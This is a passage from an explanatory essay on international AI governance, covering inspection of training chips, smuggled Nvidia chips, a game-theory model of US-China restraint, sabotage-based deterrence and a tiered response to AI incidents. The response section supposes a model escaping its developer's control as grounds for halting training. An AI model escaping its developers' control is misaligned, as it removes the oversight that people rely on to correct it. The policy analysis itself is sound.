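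At known data centres, inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing without copying the company's secrets. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was training, and inspectors would compare the records from a random sample of chips with the developer's account of the training. If 1 per cent of the chips were being used to break the rules, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. Inspectors couldn't use this method to find undeclared chips.

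Undeclared chips are a problem because inspectors would start without knowing where many of the chips were. The broadcaster YTN, cited by EconoTimes, reported in November 2026 that at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached Chinese companies through a single network, despite American export controls. A treaty that both the American and Chinese governments wanted would, however, be easier to enforce than controls that one of them opposes.

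*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, concluded that governments could eventually combine six largely independent methods for detecting violations, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. If each method had a 25 per cent chance of catching a violation, and the methods were fully independent, there would be an 82 per cent chance that at least one would catch it. The paper also warned that many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

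Research is much harder to monitor than chips. A better training method can fit in a few pages, and a small team can develop it on computers that look like any other company's. Placing outside evaluators in each company would help. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that some regulators place in banks. But a government could still deny them access, as Iran did with nuclear inspectors. China and the United States would probably not admit each other's evaluators to their best laboratories without strong protection for trade and military secrets.

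Within a few years, governments could probably check a limit on very large training runs at known sites. They could not yet rely on inspections to enforce a low limit or a ban on research. Mistrust is also likely to slow the first steps, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). The Brookings researcher Kyle Chan suggests starting by sharing non-sensitive technical information.

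### Is restraint in each country's interest?

The legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. People who reject limits usually see a prisoner's dilemma instead, in which each state does better by racing, whatever the other does.

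A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose, with invented values, that a country's future is worth 60 if both countries hold back, 50 if both race, 100 if it races alone and 20 if only its rival races. If either country races, there is some probability of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If a country cheats and is caught in time, its rival starts racing too, and the cheating country gets 50 instead of 100.

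| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Probability of catastrophe above which restraint pays, if the rival holds back |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 25% | 31% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 75% | 4% |
| 80% | 0% |

The countries face a prisoner's dilemma below these probabilities and a coordination problem like the one in Milinski's climate game above them. Martin and Kelly's conclusion therefore holds in this model if the danger is great enough or inspections are good enough.

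The model also shows why verification matters so much when experts disagree about the danger. With a 75 per cent chance of detecting cheating, restraint would be justified at the 20 per cent risk estimated by the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate on AI, but not at the sceptics' 0.12 per cent. With a detection rate slightly above 80 per cent, restraint would be justified at either estimate.

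But inspections can't persuade a country that expects to win an open race. If the United States valued a race between the two countries at 70 instead of 50, restraint would be worthwhile for it only when the chance of catastrophe exceeded 14 per cent, however good the inspections were. The expectation of winning is probably the main obstacle in Washington. American negotiators might accept limits that preserved their country's lead, but China would have little reason to agree.

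China's motives are hard to judge. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control. Chinese ministries have proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly because of the risk of AI escaping control. Beijing may be sincerely worried, but because China has fewer advanced chips, it would also benefit from slowing its rival.

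Some strategists expect threats to work better than treaties. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a country close to dominating AI should expect its rivals to sabotage its projects, and that this prospect would deter it. Threatening sabotage requires less trust than a treaty, but there is no agreed threshold for carrying out the threat, and each country would have to guess how close the other was to dominating AI. A false alarm could lead to an attack on a data centre, and perhaps to a war.

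### What a triggered response would involve

None of the main proposals sets out a full international response, but their parts can be combined into a tiered one:

| Response | Who would have to act | When it could end |
|---|---|---|
| Warn other governments and share technical details | The government where the incident happened | When the governments agree on the cause |
| Stop using the model to improve AI | The developer | After 60–90 days, unless a regulator extends the period |
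| Block the model's release or restrict its use | National regulators | When independent evaluators accept the safeguards |
| Stop all training above a set amount of computation | Every country with large data centres | When an agreed international body judges that training can resume safely |

Warnings cause little disruption, so a near miss like the July incident is enough to trigger them. Stopping all large training runs would be far more disruptive, and governments would want stronger evidence first, such as a model that had escaped its developer's control or several independent tests that showed a dangerous ability. Data centres could keep running existing models during the halt, provided inspectors could tell whether the chips were being used to train new ones.

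Countries outside the agreement would also need a reason to comply. Members could refuse to sell them chips or chipmaking machines, which only a few companies can supply. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. Few governments would endorse that in advance, particularly against a nuclear power.

Any such response would work best before a dangerous model left its developer's control. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, as long as nobody has stolen it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them, and governments cannot recall the copies, even by treaty. For models that developers intend to publish, the trigger therefore has to be checked before release.
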